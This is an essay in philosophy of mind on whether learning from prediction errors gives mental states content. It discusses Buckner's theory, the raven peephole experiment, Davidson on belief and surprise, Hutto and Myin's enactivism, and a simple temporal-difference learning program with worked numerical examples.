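A network that predicts its own input doesn't need anyone to supply the correct answer, because the next input is the answer. *Correcting the hebbian mistake* describes some older theories of the hippocampus in which comparing prediction with input produces only one overall measure of surprise. Backpropagation uses a separate error for each output, so the network can register what was missing and not only that something was.

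Two opposed pressures shape the hidden layer. Predictive differentiation separates patterns that lead to different outcomes. Buckner illustrates it with William James, who could hardly tell claret from Burgundy until he learned, with practice, to notice the slight differences in taste that predicted the label. Redundancy compression merges patterns that predict the same things. The hidden layer has too few units to store every regularity separately, so changing one pattern disturbs others that share its units. The network makes fewer errors overall if it doesn't use units for distinctions that predict nothing. James thought we would probably not distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

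Buckner describes the result using the idea of an attractor basin. In this picture, each point in a landscape is a possible set of features for N to indicate, and the height of the ground is the resulting prediction error. Learning moves N downhill toward the nearest hollow. The hollows usually correspond to things whose features reliably occur together, such as ducks. N therefore has its forward-looking content as soon as it is on the slope of a particular hollow, long before it reaches the bottom.

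### The big kitty at the zoo

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said "Look at the big kitty!" Suppose its fur and whiskers activated her "cat" pattern, including a hidden unit with an activity of 0.8. In the simplest kind of output layer, a connection's weight changes by the learning rate, here 0.1, times the error, times the hidden unit's activity. Both numbers are invented.

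| Feature | Predicted | Actual | Error | Change in connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.008 |
| Small enough to pick up | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.072 |
| Miaow | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.048 |
| Roar | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.072 |

These changes alone would make her expect a little more roaring from the cat at home, which would cause new errors. She can predict both animals well only if they activate different hidden patterns. Backpropagation therefore also adjusts the earlier connections, so size and stripes begin to affect which pattern becomes active.

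Before this learning, the child may have had no representation of cats, only one of cats-or-tigers-or-lions, in which case she made no mistake. Or she may have represented cats and wrongly applied that representation to a tiger. Buckner prefers the second description because her experience with domestic cats explains what she said. Her past performance doesn't support this choice, since she was never any better at telling cats from tigers. But we can reliably predict that she will learn the difference, as most children do.

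A reviewer asked whether learning could just as well turn her representation into one of tigers. Buckner answers that it depends on which change is overwhelmingly more likely in her environment. He allows that a representation might lie midway between two hollows and split in two, and that this might be true of a child at three but not at five. This answer is reasonable, but such a representation isn't heading towards any single property, so the definition leaves it unclear whether the younger child made a mistake.

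### Ravens and a peephole

Buckner wants a theory of content to help scientists who agree about how an animal behaves but disagree about what it represents. In a 2000 experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one for food preferred food that a barrier hid from its rival. Some researchers concluded that chimpanzees represent what others see. Sceptics replied that chimpanzees might represent only line of gaze, an unobstructed line from the rival's eyes to the food.

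Buckner had argued in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* (2014) that this dispute is a special case of a general problem. People recognise cows by their looks, mooing and the smell of manure, and a suitably disguised horse would fool anybody, so a person's concept of a cow correlates more closely with these cues than with cows. If that doesn't show that people represent only the cues, then a chimpanzee's reliance on gaze doesn't show that it represents only gaze. Following an idea from Dretske (1986), Buckner proposed testing whether an animal can learn new cues for the same thing.

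In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), Buckner and the biologists Bugnyar and Reber ran a test of this kind on ravens, which hide food and steal one another's stores. They tested ten hand-raised birds in Austria, using two adjacent rooms. The wall between the rooms had windows with wooden covers, and each cover had a peephole two centimetres wide.

Each raven learned about the peepholes by stealing cheese it had watched being hidden. An experimenter in the second room called the bird and showed it a piece of cheese through a peephole. While the bird watched, the experimenter buried the cheese in the sand, then let the bird in to search. To qualify for the test, a raven had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. One raven was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out, which left nine.

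In the test, each raven had four minutes to hide food in the first room.

| Condition | Windows | Peepholes | Second room | Trials per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Open | Closed | Ravens that the bird can see and hear | 4 |
| Non-observed | Closed | Closed | Ravens that the bird can only hear | 4 |
| Peephole | Closed | One open | No raven, but a hidden loudspeaker playing calls and wingbeats | 2 |

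The ravens finished hiding their food faster with a peephole open than in the non-observed condition (P = 0.012), and they went back less often to improve their hiding places (P = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly between the peephole and observed conditions. But the difference in speed was fairly close to significance (P = 0.08), and with only nine birds, a non-significant result is weak evidence that there was no difference.

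No rival's eyes were visible in the peephole condition, and the birds had never hidden food near an open peephole. Buckner explains the result by redundancy compression. While stealing, a raven discovered that it could find hidden food by looking through a peephole, just as it could by looking through an open window, so it merged the two situations into one representation. Whatever it already expected from being watched in the open, including the theft of its food, then carried over to the peephole. Since the ravens could connect a new cue with the old ones, Buckner concludes that their representation was about seeing even when gaze was the only cue they used.

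He also claims that only a forward-looking interpretation could have provided the resources to devise the experiment. This seems too strong. Emery and Clayton (2016) point out in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* that the design adapts one Cecilia Heyes suggested for chimpanzees in 1998. In her version, the chimpanzees would wear either clear or opaque goggles, and she would then test how they behaved towards others wearing them.

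### What the sceptics answered

Emery and Clayton welcomed the experiment but objected that birds don't typically protect their stores through speed and return visits, and that the experimenters had chosen these measures after the fact. Bugnyar and colleagues had chosen the measures that distinguished the observed from the non-observed condition in the first trials, before the birds knew about the peepholes. That largely answers the complaint, but the same trials also counted towards the averages in the final comparison, which could slightly exaggerate the effect.

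Another possible explanation is that hearing an unseen bird made the ravens generally cautious. Bugnyar and colleagues replied that cautious birds would have hidden less food or kept away from it, whereas these ravens still went back to look at their hiding places and only touched them less. But all the peephole trials used recordings, while the sounds in the non-observed trials came from live ravens. Trials with recordings and closed peepholes would have separated the peephole's effect from the loudspeaker's.

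The most interesting reason for doubt is that the ravens did not clearly avoid hiding food in the area visible through the open peephole, as a bird that understood seeing might be expected to do. They made on average 2.78 hiding places outside this area and 1.78 inside it, but the difference was not significant. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, find the change in speed hard to explain unless the birds had some knowledge that others might see them. But they think it is too early to label that knowledge, and that the finding is little help in building a model of the raven's mind.

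When a researcher says that an animal attributes a mental state to another, Robert Lurz, one of the sceptics, replaces the mental state with the observable evidence for it. That approach could apply to the ravens, which might have represented only "an opening onto a room with a raven in it". This description covers both windows and peepholes, and it fits the ravens' failure to consider the angle of view better than "seeing" does.

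Buckner could answer that the ravens don't need to be good at judging angles yet, as long as they would improve with experience. Experimenters could test this by letting a thief take only the food visible through the peephole, over many trials. If the ravens began to hide their food out of the thief's view, that would support "seeing". If they never did, Buckner's own theory would favour the cruder content. The original peephole experiment shows that ravens can extend an expectation to a new cue, but the experimenters didn't test whether the birds would revise that expectation after it failed.

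### Three charges against the theory

Buckner answers the charge that his theory is circular. The theory explains content by the correction of errors, but an error seems to be a failure to match that content. He replies that the system corrects errors without ever comparing anything with its forward-looking content. When a decoy activates the dog's "duck" state, the dog expects quacking and feathers because it has learned to associate them with that state. These expectations have only Tier 1 or Tier 2 contents. When the quacking doesn't come, the mismatch produces a revision, and nobody has to know that the state's forward-looking content is ducks.

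This is a good answer, and it gives Beisecker the way he lacked to get from a mismatch inside the creature to a falsehood about the world. A single mismatch doesn't show that the dog was wrong about ducks, since a real duck may keep quiet, and a well-made decoy might produce no mismatch on a short visit. But over many encounters the mismatches bring the state closer to indicating ducks, and the direction of that change determines which of its activations were false. Buckner seems to go too far when he says there would be no prediction error if a state already indicated its content, since someone who recognises every duck will still sometimes be surprised by what a duck does.

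The answer also shows how much the theory depends on the past, since the expected features get their contents from evolution and earlier learning. The dilemma Buckner raised against Dretske applies again to the contents that come from learning.

A second objection is that the theory involves backwards causation, because a future state of the animal would have to affect what its present state means. Buckner replies that the error signal depends only on present expectations and present input. The theory refers to the future only when it describes what the system is disposed to do, and the system has that disposition now, just as a glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it.

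A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that if the missing quack causes the revision, the fact that the state is about ducks seems to play no part in causing it. According to Buckner, Dretske gave up his own forward-looking view because he thought it couldn't explain how content affects behaviour. Buckner thinks it can. Ascribing the content "duck" lets us predict which new cues the dog will learn and which mistakes it will stop making, which we couldn't do from a list of its present cues. That makes the ascription useful to an observer, but it doesn't show that the content has an effect on the dog.

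The remaining objection is that any revision becomes correct by definition. Buckner denies this, because a bad revision leads to more prediction errors and the system tends to undo it. A child who concluded from the tiger that kitties roar would soon be wrong about the cat at home. This shows that a single revision can be a mistake, but not that the most likely end of a series of revisions could be one. If a child would go on calling ocelots cats for life, however much evidence she got, then Buckner must say that her representation covers ocelots too and that she is right. He accepts this consequence and holds that nobody should ascribe contents to an animal that go beyond what it could ever learn to distinguish.

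### Why the correct answers must not come from outside

Many artificial networks learn by supervised methods. A programmer shows the network a photograph, the network outputs "dog", but the programmer's label is "cat". Buckner excludes this kind of learning from his theory. The person who supplies the label already knows what the network's states are supposed to represent, so the network's standard of error depends on that person's thoughts. A theory that relied on such learning would explain the content of the network's states by the content of the person's thoughts, and the charge of circularity would succeed.

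The distinction is important, but Buckner's examples don't fit neatly on one side of it. His daughter probably learned that the animal was a tiger because somebody told her, and James learned about wine from labels. Buckner can say that a spoken correction is part of the input the child tries to predict. She hears "tiger" when she expected "kitty", and she can weigh this against what else she knows. But an engineer could also include a label in a network's input and have the network predict it, so the mere presence of a label can't be what matters. A better test is whether the system's errors would still change it in roughly the same direction without the teacher. The child would still find that tigers don't behave like cats, while a network that depends on labels would have nothing to correct it.

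### Pain and Mann's two sources of content

Buckner uses one account for everything in Tier 3. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, think a single predictive system needs two accounts. They discuss predictive processing, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy of models. Each model predicts the activity of the one below it, and prediction errors pass back up.

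Suppose someone wakes at night and thinks there is a sinister figure in the corner. This hypothesis explains what she sees and leads her to predict that she will see the figure better with the light on. She turns on the light, the prediction fails, and she forms a new hypothesis that there are clothes on a chair.

Pain and Mann think the models get their content from structural resemblance, meaning that the probabilities in a model match the way causes and effects are connected in the world. They take this part of their account from Gładziejewski.

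The signals that pass between models get their content from a history of selection, as in Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics. One model sends a signal and another adjusts to it, and evolution or learning has shaped both to produce a common effect. The signal represents whatever must be true for the receiver's response to succeed. A prediction represents upcoming input and, through it, something in the world. A prediction error represents how far a prediction was off, so it represents another representation.

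This raises the objection that a model seems to need error signals before it can represent anything, but an error signal must be about a prediction. Pain and Mann reply that resemblance gives a model its content, perhaps starting with some rough structure present from birth, and that error signals only improve the model's accuracy.

If this is right, correcting errors doesn't give the model its content, contrary to Buckner. But resemblance alone doesn't settle what a model is about, since the same pattern of probabilities may match many different things in the world. To choose among them, Pain and Mann can appeal to the model's function, which in their account is to minimise prediction error and thereby, usually, to represent the world accurately. Buckner can appeal to what the model would come to match better as it corrects its errors. His answer has the advantage of allowing a poor model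 to be about something it hardly resembles yet.

### A duplicate without a past and twins with different futures

Swampman is a good test of how much Buckner's theory depends on history, though Buckner suggests at the end of his 2014 paper that philosophers might set Swampman aside and work on practical cases. Suppose a bird physically identical to one of the trained ravens forms by chance. For Dretske, its states have no content at first, because it has learned nothing. If content depends only on how the bird would revise its states, its states have the same contents as the trained raven's in the same surroundings.

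Buckner's full theory may not allow this. If Tier 1 and Tier 2 contents require a history, the duplicate lacks them, and Tier 3 is supposed to build on them. But he could point out that his definition requires N only to indicate certain features, which the duplicate's states do from the start. On Pain and Mann's account, the duplicate's models could have content immediately because of what they resemble, but its signals would have no content until a selection process had shaped them.

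The theories also differ on learners who have the same past but different futures. Suppose twin sisters aged three have identical brains and identical experience of cats. One stays at home, and the other moves to a part of Madagascar with no cats but many fossas, which are catlike predators. Before either has learned anything new, each sees a fossa and calls it a kitty. The sister at home sees hers in a zoo.

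A theory based on history implies that both sisters are wrong, because both learned the representation from cats. On Buckner's theory, the sister at home is wrong, since correcting her errors will bring her representation back to cats. The other sister's representation will probably come to fit fossas, in which case it is already about fossas and she is right. The coin machine's standard changed in much the same way when it arrived in Panama, though it changed because of the new owners' intentions.

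Surroundings may affect content. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, people who are alike on the inside mean different liquids by "water" because different liquids fill their rivers. But Putnam's people have always lived with their own liquid, whereas the child in Madagascar has only just arrived. Most people would say that she mistook a fossa for a cat, and that the meaning might change later if she stayed. Buckner welcomes questions about when a content changes, but his definition needs a way to decide which environment counts. It seems odd that her correct remark should become a mistake because her parents buy tickets to fly home in a month.

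### "Properly functioning" learning

Buckner's definition refers to properly functioning learning, and it needs that qualification. Suppose an illness damages a child's memory, so that each revision makes her "kitty" pattern respond more strongly to loud noises. Without the qualification, the definition would imply that her representation is about loud noises, rather than that it is still about cats and the illness is making it respond to the wrong things.

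But something must make the healthy way of learning count as the proper one. For Pain and Mann, a thing's proper function is an effect for which some selection process has favoured it. If Buckner means this too, then natural selection sets the standard for the learning, which in turn sets the standard for everything else. A chance duplicate would then have no Tier 3 contents, because its learning would have no function. This also falls short of the independent standard Beisecker wanted.

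The dependence is limited, though, because selection would determine only that the mechanism is supposed to reduce prediction errors, not that a particular state is about cats or peepholes. The same mechanism could give a raven contents that no ancestor of ravens ever had. The raven would then have more independence than Dennett allowed his survival robot, but not complete independence.

Buckner could instead say that learning functions properly when its revisions reduce prediction error in the long run. We could check this by watching the child, without knowing her ancestry. Her damaged memory would fail the test, because a "kitty" pattern that responds to loud noises predicts badly. A healthy duplicate of her that arose by chance would pass. This seems the better reading for a forward-looking theory. Its weakness is that a system can also reduce its errors by avoiding the situations that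 would produce them, as the beetle does if it never squeezes a red pod.

The thermostat that learns when to start the boiler also passes this test. Its one adjustable number gradually becomes a better indicator of how long the room takes to warm up, so on a literal reading of the definition, the number has forward-looking content. Buckner wants to reserve Tier 3 for flexible learners that can learn to use new cues, as the ravens did with the peephole. That restriction is sensible, but it concerns how a system learns. A system can form expectations, act on them and revise them when they fail without being able to learn to use new cues.

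## A person who finds out she was mistaken: must the learner grasp its error?

When people learn from a mistake, they often think that they were wrong. The learning thermostat changes its lead time after a cold morning without any such thought. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature has no beliefs unless it can think that it was wrong, and that only creatures with language can think this. If he is right, the beetle, the rat and the raven have no beliefs to revise after a failure, though they may revise something else.

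### The coin in the pocket

In Davidson's example, a man believes there is a coin in his pocket. He empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. According to Davidson, to be surprised the man must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and so come to think that his earlier belief was false. Losing the belief isn't enough. Davidson distinguishes surprise from being startled, which requires no beliefs. A loud bang can startle a baby who expected nothing.

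The whole argument has six steps.

1. A creature that has a belief, at least one like the belief about the coin, can be surprised if it turns out to be false.
2. To be surprised, the creature must be aware of a contrast between what it believed and what it has come to believe.
3. This awareness is a belief about a belief, so the creature must have the concept of belief.
4. Beliefs are states that can be true or false, so a creature with this concept also has the concept of objective truth, of how things are regardless of what anyone thinks.
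5. Only a creature that communicates in language can have the concept of objective truth.
6. Therefore, only creatures with language have beliefs.

Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, note that Davidson himself often put the word "argument" in scare quotes here.

### How much is in the concept of belief?

In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies (2015) says the argument depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. She considers three possibilities and finds that the argument has a false premise under each.

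On the most demanding reading, having the concept of belief requires being able to attribute false beliefs to others. Psychologists test this in children with stories. In one, a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another. Children are asked where he will look when he comes back, and most under about four point to where the chocolate really is. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. So having beliefs doesn't require the concept in this sense. Some psychologists object that the usual tests demand too much language or self-control, and they report signs of the concept in infants who cannot speak yet. If they are right, the concept doesn't require language. Roskies doesn't have to take sides, because Davidson's argument fails either way.

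On the least demanding reading, the learner need only grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks Davidson has this reading in mind, since he treats surprise as the mark of having the concept. But infants seem capable of surprise. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, then put a second toy behind the screen while they watched. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that conflict with what they have seen.

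Davidson could reply that the infants were only startled. Roskies thinks they did more, because they compared the scene with what they expected, and what they saw overrode the expectation. But the learning thermostat's reading also overrides its prediction, and the thermostat surely has no concept of reality. The infants' long looks are therefore weak evidence that they have even a minimal concept of reality. Davidson's argument still has a problem, though. Step 2 is false if detecting a mismatch is enough for surprise, and if surprise requires more, we need some reason to accept step 1, that every creature with beliefs can be surprised.

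The third reading lies between these two and requires the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. If chimpanzees or ravens can attribute seeing to a rival, some such attributions don't require language. Roskies allows that attributing beliefs may require language. But then it is unclear why a creature should need this ability to have beliefs, since it can think about its own beliefs only if it already has some. She concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes its meaning between them, in which case his conclusion doesn't follow.

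Beisecker reduces the argument to two premises: a believer must have the concept of belief, and anyone with this concept must interpret what others say. In *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk*, he finds Davidson's defence of them too compressed to be convincing, and Roger Fellows's new arguments for them don't persuade him either. He also doubts that the concept of belief deserves special significance. His own theory suggests one reason. If creatures differ in the kinds of mistakes they can make, a creature that acquires the concept of belief can make a new kind, about what somebody believes. It isn't obvious why this should turn its earlier failures into genuine mistakes.

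### Changing, registering and understanding

Davidson's example helps distinguish three things that can happen after an expectation fails. In it, a woman talking to a friend reaches into her pocket for a coin that isn't there.

- She might slip on the ice a moment later, hit her head and forget the whole morning. Her expectation has then changed after the error, but not in response to it.
- Her hand might move to the other pocket while she goes on talking. Something in her has registered the error, because what she does next depends on whether she found what she expected.
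- She might think, "I was sure I had one." She has then understood the error as an error.

The learning criterion requires the second of these and a lasting change in the expectation. The woman doesn't have to understand her error, because none of the four steps requires her to think about an expectation.

Rowlands and Monsó defend a similar view of surprise. In their example, a dog called Hugo goes out of the back door as usual, sees a large bullfrog on the patio and freezes for about thirty seconds. They explain the freezing by a mechanism that detects a mismatch between what Hugo expected and what is there. On their view, Davidson confused being aware of a belief with being aware of its content. The man with the empty pocket has to notice that there is no coin where there should have been one, which is a fact about his pocket rather than his mind.

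In *Explaining without language*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews describes a scout who leads his group to a place where there are no animals to hunt. He could excuse himself by saying that in the dark he believed he was going north. But he could also just say "this is the wrong place", without mentioning his beliefs. So understanding an error might mean only seeing that the place is wrong, without thinking that one's belief was false.

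In *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors*, Andrews also collects reports of animals that seem to notice their own slips. An orangutan called Siti was about to bite a piece of rattan four leaves down instead of the usual three. She paused, looked at the tip, moved up one leaf and bit there. Konrad Lorenz had a goose that always walked up to a mirror before going upstairs to bed. One evening he let it in late and it ran straight upstairs, paused, went back down to the mirror and then returned upstairs. Andrews and Santiago Amaya hold that an animal that recognises and repairs a mistake is responsive to norms, whether or not it has beliefs about beliefs.

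These are only anecdotes, and the goose may just have been completing a habit. Even at face value, they show that the animals registered errors, but not that they learned from them or understood them. In some experiments, animals decline a test they would probably fail. Peter Carruthers suggests that they may be responding to the weakness of a belief, or to a feeling of not knowing how to go on.

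Rowlands and Monsó's explanation of surprise also supports the learning criterion less than it may seem to. Their mechanism detects a mismatch between the content of Hugo's belief and the world, so they assume that his belief has content. If it does, he can be surprised without thinking about his own mind. But this doesn't explain how detecting a mismatch could give a state its content.

### Why it might take two

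Davidson's support for step 5 bears on this problem more directly. When a child learns to say "cormorant" at the sight of one, her response has many causes, including the bird, the light it reflects and the activity in her eyes. Davidson thinks nothing in the child alone determines which of these causes her response is about. But a teacher is also responding to the bird, and to what the child says, so the causal chains leading to their responses meet at the bird. He calls this triangulation. The teacher also provides a test of success that doesn't depend only on how things seem to the child.

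This challenge is serious because nothing in the beetle settled whether it had been wrong about nectar or only about a taste. Roskies has two objections to Davidson's solution. First, triangulation doesn't require language, because two creatures could respond jointly to an object without speaking. Second, the child must already take the teacher to be part of the external world, so triangulation can't be how the child first comes to distinguish that world from her own mind.

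A companion may also settle less than Davidson hoped. Triangulation may help to show which object a response is about without showing which feature of the object matters. If two beetles squeeze the same pod and both taste saccharin, the pod is a common cause of their responses, but its sweetness may be one too. Neither beetle gives the other any reason to expect nectar rather than something sweet.

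### The hard problem of content

Several philosophers, including Robert Brandom and John Haugeland, argue that thoughts get their content from public practices in which people hold one another to shared norms. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a related view, radical enactivism. *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content* (Korbak, 2019) summarises it as holding that cognition doesn't essentially involve content, and that explanations in terms of content are appropriate only where social and linguistic practices support them.

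Hutto and Myin's main argument is what they call the hard problem of content. Smoke covaries with fire, but the smoke isn't true or false. A naturalistic theory that starts only with covariation therefore has to explain what could turn it into content.

Making the covariation more exact doesn't help. The standard measure is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities, and the sum covers every pair. If half of all days are stormy and a barometer reads "storm" on exactly those days, its reading and the weather share one bit of information. If it reads "storm" on 90 per cent of the stormy days and 10 per cent of the calm ones, they share about 0.53 bits. If it reads "storm" on exactly the calm days, they again share one bit, although the barometer is wrong every day.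 The measure is also symmetrical, so the weather carries as much information about the barometer as the barometer does about the weather, but nobody would say that the weather is about the barometer.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can share a lot of information with some feature of its surroundings without having any state that represents that feature. The paper accepts that learning can produce rich statistical encodings in a system that starts without representations. But it counts a state as a representation, in the relevant sense, only if how the system uses the state depends on what the state is about.

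The hard problem also affects Buckner's theory, on which error correction makes a state better at indicating something, because a better indicator may still be only an indicator. Buckner can reply that the direction of improvement sets a standard that the present state can fall short of. But a new shoe also fits its owner better as it stretches where it pinches, and it isn't about her foot. Unlike the shoe, the dog that learns to ignore decoys registers its mismatches and uses them, but Hutto and Myin can still ask why registering a mismatch should turn an indicator into something that is true or false.

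### Directedness without content

The view that all content comes from public practice has a difficulty of its own. To join a game of football, a child has to recognise the ball, see that the others intend to play and want to play too. If these mental states already have content, not all content can come from public practice.

Hutto and Glenda Satne try to avoid this circle by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. Beliefs and desires have content, and only participants in social practices have them. The more basic kind is directedness without content, in which a creature responds selectively to certain things because of the history of its species. A frog is directed at flies but doesn't represent them as flies or as anything else. Infants also begin with this directedness, which lets them join the social practices that give them content.

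If learners have only this basic kind of intentionality, the learning criterion is false. A rat could go through all four steps, directed at food throughout, without being in any state that was correct or mistaken. Learning would make it better at getting food but would not make its earlier responses false.

The objection from animal minds is that directedness cannot explain what many animals do. If an animal is directed at an object without representing it in any particular way, it should respond to the object in the same way each time, unless something like a broken leg or a predator prevents it. Some learning fits this account. An animal that used to eat a food but now always avoids it, after becoming ill several times, may only have replaced one fixed response with another. But an animal that eats a fruit when it is hungry and throws it at an enemy during a fight seems to represent the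 fruit in two different ways.

Hutto and Satne could answer that the animal has two fixed responses, one to fruit when it is hungry and another to fruit during a fight. Scrub jays are harder to explain this way. They hide both food that spoils and food that keeps, and a jay's response to a hiding place depends on what it put there, how long ago it did so, and what it has since learned about whether that food spoils. A list of fixed responses would have to be very long, and it would need new entries whenever the jay learned about another food. Bennett's unity condition would favour explaining the jay's behaviour by what it expects to find.

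There is good reason to think the jay has contentful states, mainly because it can combine what it has learned in different ways. The animal that merely switched from eating to avoiding also changed after bad outcomes, but its behaviour gives us much less reason to attribute content to it. This suggests that flexible use of what was learned is stronger evidence against Hutto and Satne than revision is.

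### Can learning start from nothing?

Hutto also objects to predictive processing, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its own input. To make predictions, the brain seems to need hypotheses about what causes the input, and hence contents, before it has learned anything. He calls this "bootstrap hell". Korbak replies that unsupervised learning, in which nobody supplies the correct answers, can produce representations with content. He adds that Hutto and Myin need a similar bootstrapping because, on their account, social practices have to produce content among creatures that start without any.

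Korbak uses Brian Skyrms's work on how signals acquire meaning as one illustration. In a simple game of the kind Skyrms studies, two players learn by reward.

1. The world is in one of two states, each equally likely, and only the sender can see which.
2. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one red and one blue ball. It draws a ball from the urn for the present state and shows the colour to the receiver.
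3. The receiver has an urn for each colour, containing one ball for each of two acts. It draws a ball from the urn for the colour it sees and performs that act.
4. Each act suits one of the states. If the act is suitable, both players return their balls and add another of the same kind. Otherwise, they only return them.

After one success, the chance that the sender will choose the same colour in that state rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In the long run, red becomes paired with one state and the act that suits it, and blue with the other. Which colour goes with which state depends on early luck. An observer could then call a red signal misleading if it was sent in the state paired with blue. Neither player needed to understand anything, or to mean anything by red at the start.

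Hutto and Myin can reply that these players have only coordinated their behaviour, and that the talk of meaning comes from the observer. They can say the same of any learning system, however well it predicts. Korbak's claim that unsupervised learning produces content therefore needs an account of what content is, as well as evidence of successful learning. Skyrms's game also fits the learning criterion poorly, because its players learn only from success. A failure leaves the urns unchanged, so if red does acquire a meaning, it doesn't acquire it through error correction.

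Korbak's second argument is more effective. If content can never arise from something without content, social practices can't produce it either. If it can, Hutto and Myin must explain why a solitary learner can't produce it. They might point out that other people can treat someone's remark as a mistake when she notices nothing wrong. The beetle lacks this important resource, but agreement doesn't make people right. A whole village can agree that a mushroom is harmless and be poisoned by it. The villagers were wrong because the mushroom was poisonous, and a defender of learning will ask why a solitary animal can't be wrong for the same reason.

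### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson's interpretationism could also threaten the learning criterion. As Roskies explains, he thinks a creature has contentful states because an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour by attributing them. If only creatures with language could be interpreted, no other learner would have states with content. But Roskies finds no good argument for privileging speech. Davidson would interpret a silent person from her other behaviour, and animals provide plenty of behaviour to interpret too. Ulrike Pompe-Alama's commentary on Roskies's paper, *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, suggests that philosophers overemphasise language because they are preoccupied with how they experience their own thinking.

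Davidson has a reason to doubt that animals have beliefs as definite as ours. He discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thinks we would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up that oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and perhaps the tree the cat climbed last time. Davidson doubts that it makes sense to ask which of these the dog has in mind. He adds that nobody can have a belief about a tree without many other beliefs, for instance that trees need water and can burn.

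We can accept much of this without concluding that the dog has no thoughts. Glock's *Animals, thoughts and concepts* argues that we can ascribe only simple thoughts to animals, and that even this is awkward because our words have connections that go beyond what the animals do. So an expectation may have content without being a full belief, and the learning criterion is only the claim that learners have expectations with content.

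The dog's expectation can be false even if nobody can say exactly how the dog thinks of the tree. "That oak", "the oldest tree in sight" and "the tree the cat climbed last time" all pick out the same tree, and the cat isn't in it. The frog's case was worse, because whether it had made an error depended on how we read its state. Davidson's doubts about the dog therefore don't undermine the learning criterion, as long as something establishes that the dog expected a cat in the tree, rather than only a smell or a sound. Hutto and Myin are right that revision after a mismatch isn't enough to establish this. It would help if the dog ran to the maple when it heard a miaow from there, and watched for the cat to swerve on later chases.

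## A program that predicts its own reward

What goes on inside a short computer program is easier to establish than what goes on inside a raven or an infant, because anyone can read every line of the program. A program of about ten lines can make predictions, act on them and revise them when they fail, so it seems to meet the learning criterion. Yet few people would say that it has expectations about the world.

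Programs of this kind use temporal-difference learning, which, as Starkweather and Uchida recount, came out of computer science after psychologists had formulated the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The program stores a number for each situation and changes it like this:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The arrow means that the program replaces the old V(s) with the new value.

- s is the present situation, and s′ is the one that follows it.
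- V(s) is the number stored for s, which serves as a prediction of the reward still to come.
- r is the reward that arrives between s and s′. For the program, it is just a number read from some input.
- γ, the discount, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
- α, the learning rate, also lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far one error moves the stored number.
- δ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old prediction and what the program has now received and predicts.

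de Font Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. If r is 1 and both stored numbers are 0, then δ is 1, and the value of the sound rises. Now suppose α and γ are both 1, so that V(sound) becomes 1, and a flash begins to precede the sound. No cheese comes between the flash and the sound, but δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the flash gains value too. The learner has corrected one prediction by means of another, without waiting for the cheese.

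### Two buttons

One example is a program that plays a machine with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of presses and the right button on 30 per cent, but the program doesn't have these figures. It stores one number for each button, starting at 0.5, and its learning rate is 0.1. Each press ends a trial, so V(s′) is 0 and the error is r − V.

The program usually presses the button with the higher number, but on one trial in ten it picks at random. On average, half of those random picks land on the higher-valued button, so the program presses it on 95 per cent of trials. *Multi-armed Bandits* gives the same calculation for a program that chooses between two actions and picks at random on half of all trials. That program takes the higher-valued action 75 per cent of the time.

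| Trial | Button | Why | Reward | Error | Left afterwards | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Tie | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Left | Higher number | 1 | +0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Left | Higher number | 1 | +0.45 | 0.595 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Left | Higher number | 0 | −0.595 | 0.536 | 0.45 |
| 5 | Right | Random pick | 1 | +0.55 | 0.536 | 0.505 |
| 6 | Left | Higher number | 1 | +0.464 | 0.582 | 0.505 |

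Each stored number links an action to an outcome and helps determine which button the program presses. When the outcome differs from the number, the program changes the number and stores the new value. If the machine paid only when the program left a button alone, the program would stop pressing that button, except in its random picks. In this respect it does better than the pigeon that kept going back to pecking at a signal for food.

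The random picks let the program correct estimates it would otherwise stop testing. Suppose both numbers had started at 0 and the program always pressed the button with the higher one. After a single early win on the right, the right button's number could shrink but never return to 0, so the program would never try the left button again and never correct its wrong estimate of 0 for that button.

### Revising a number that was right

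Suppose that after many trials the number for the left button is exactly 0.8, the true proportion. The program presses the button once more. If no reward comes, the number falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72. If a reward comes, it rises to 0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.82. Either way, the program has revised a correct expectation.

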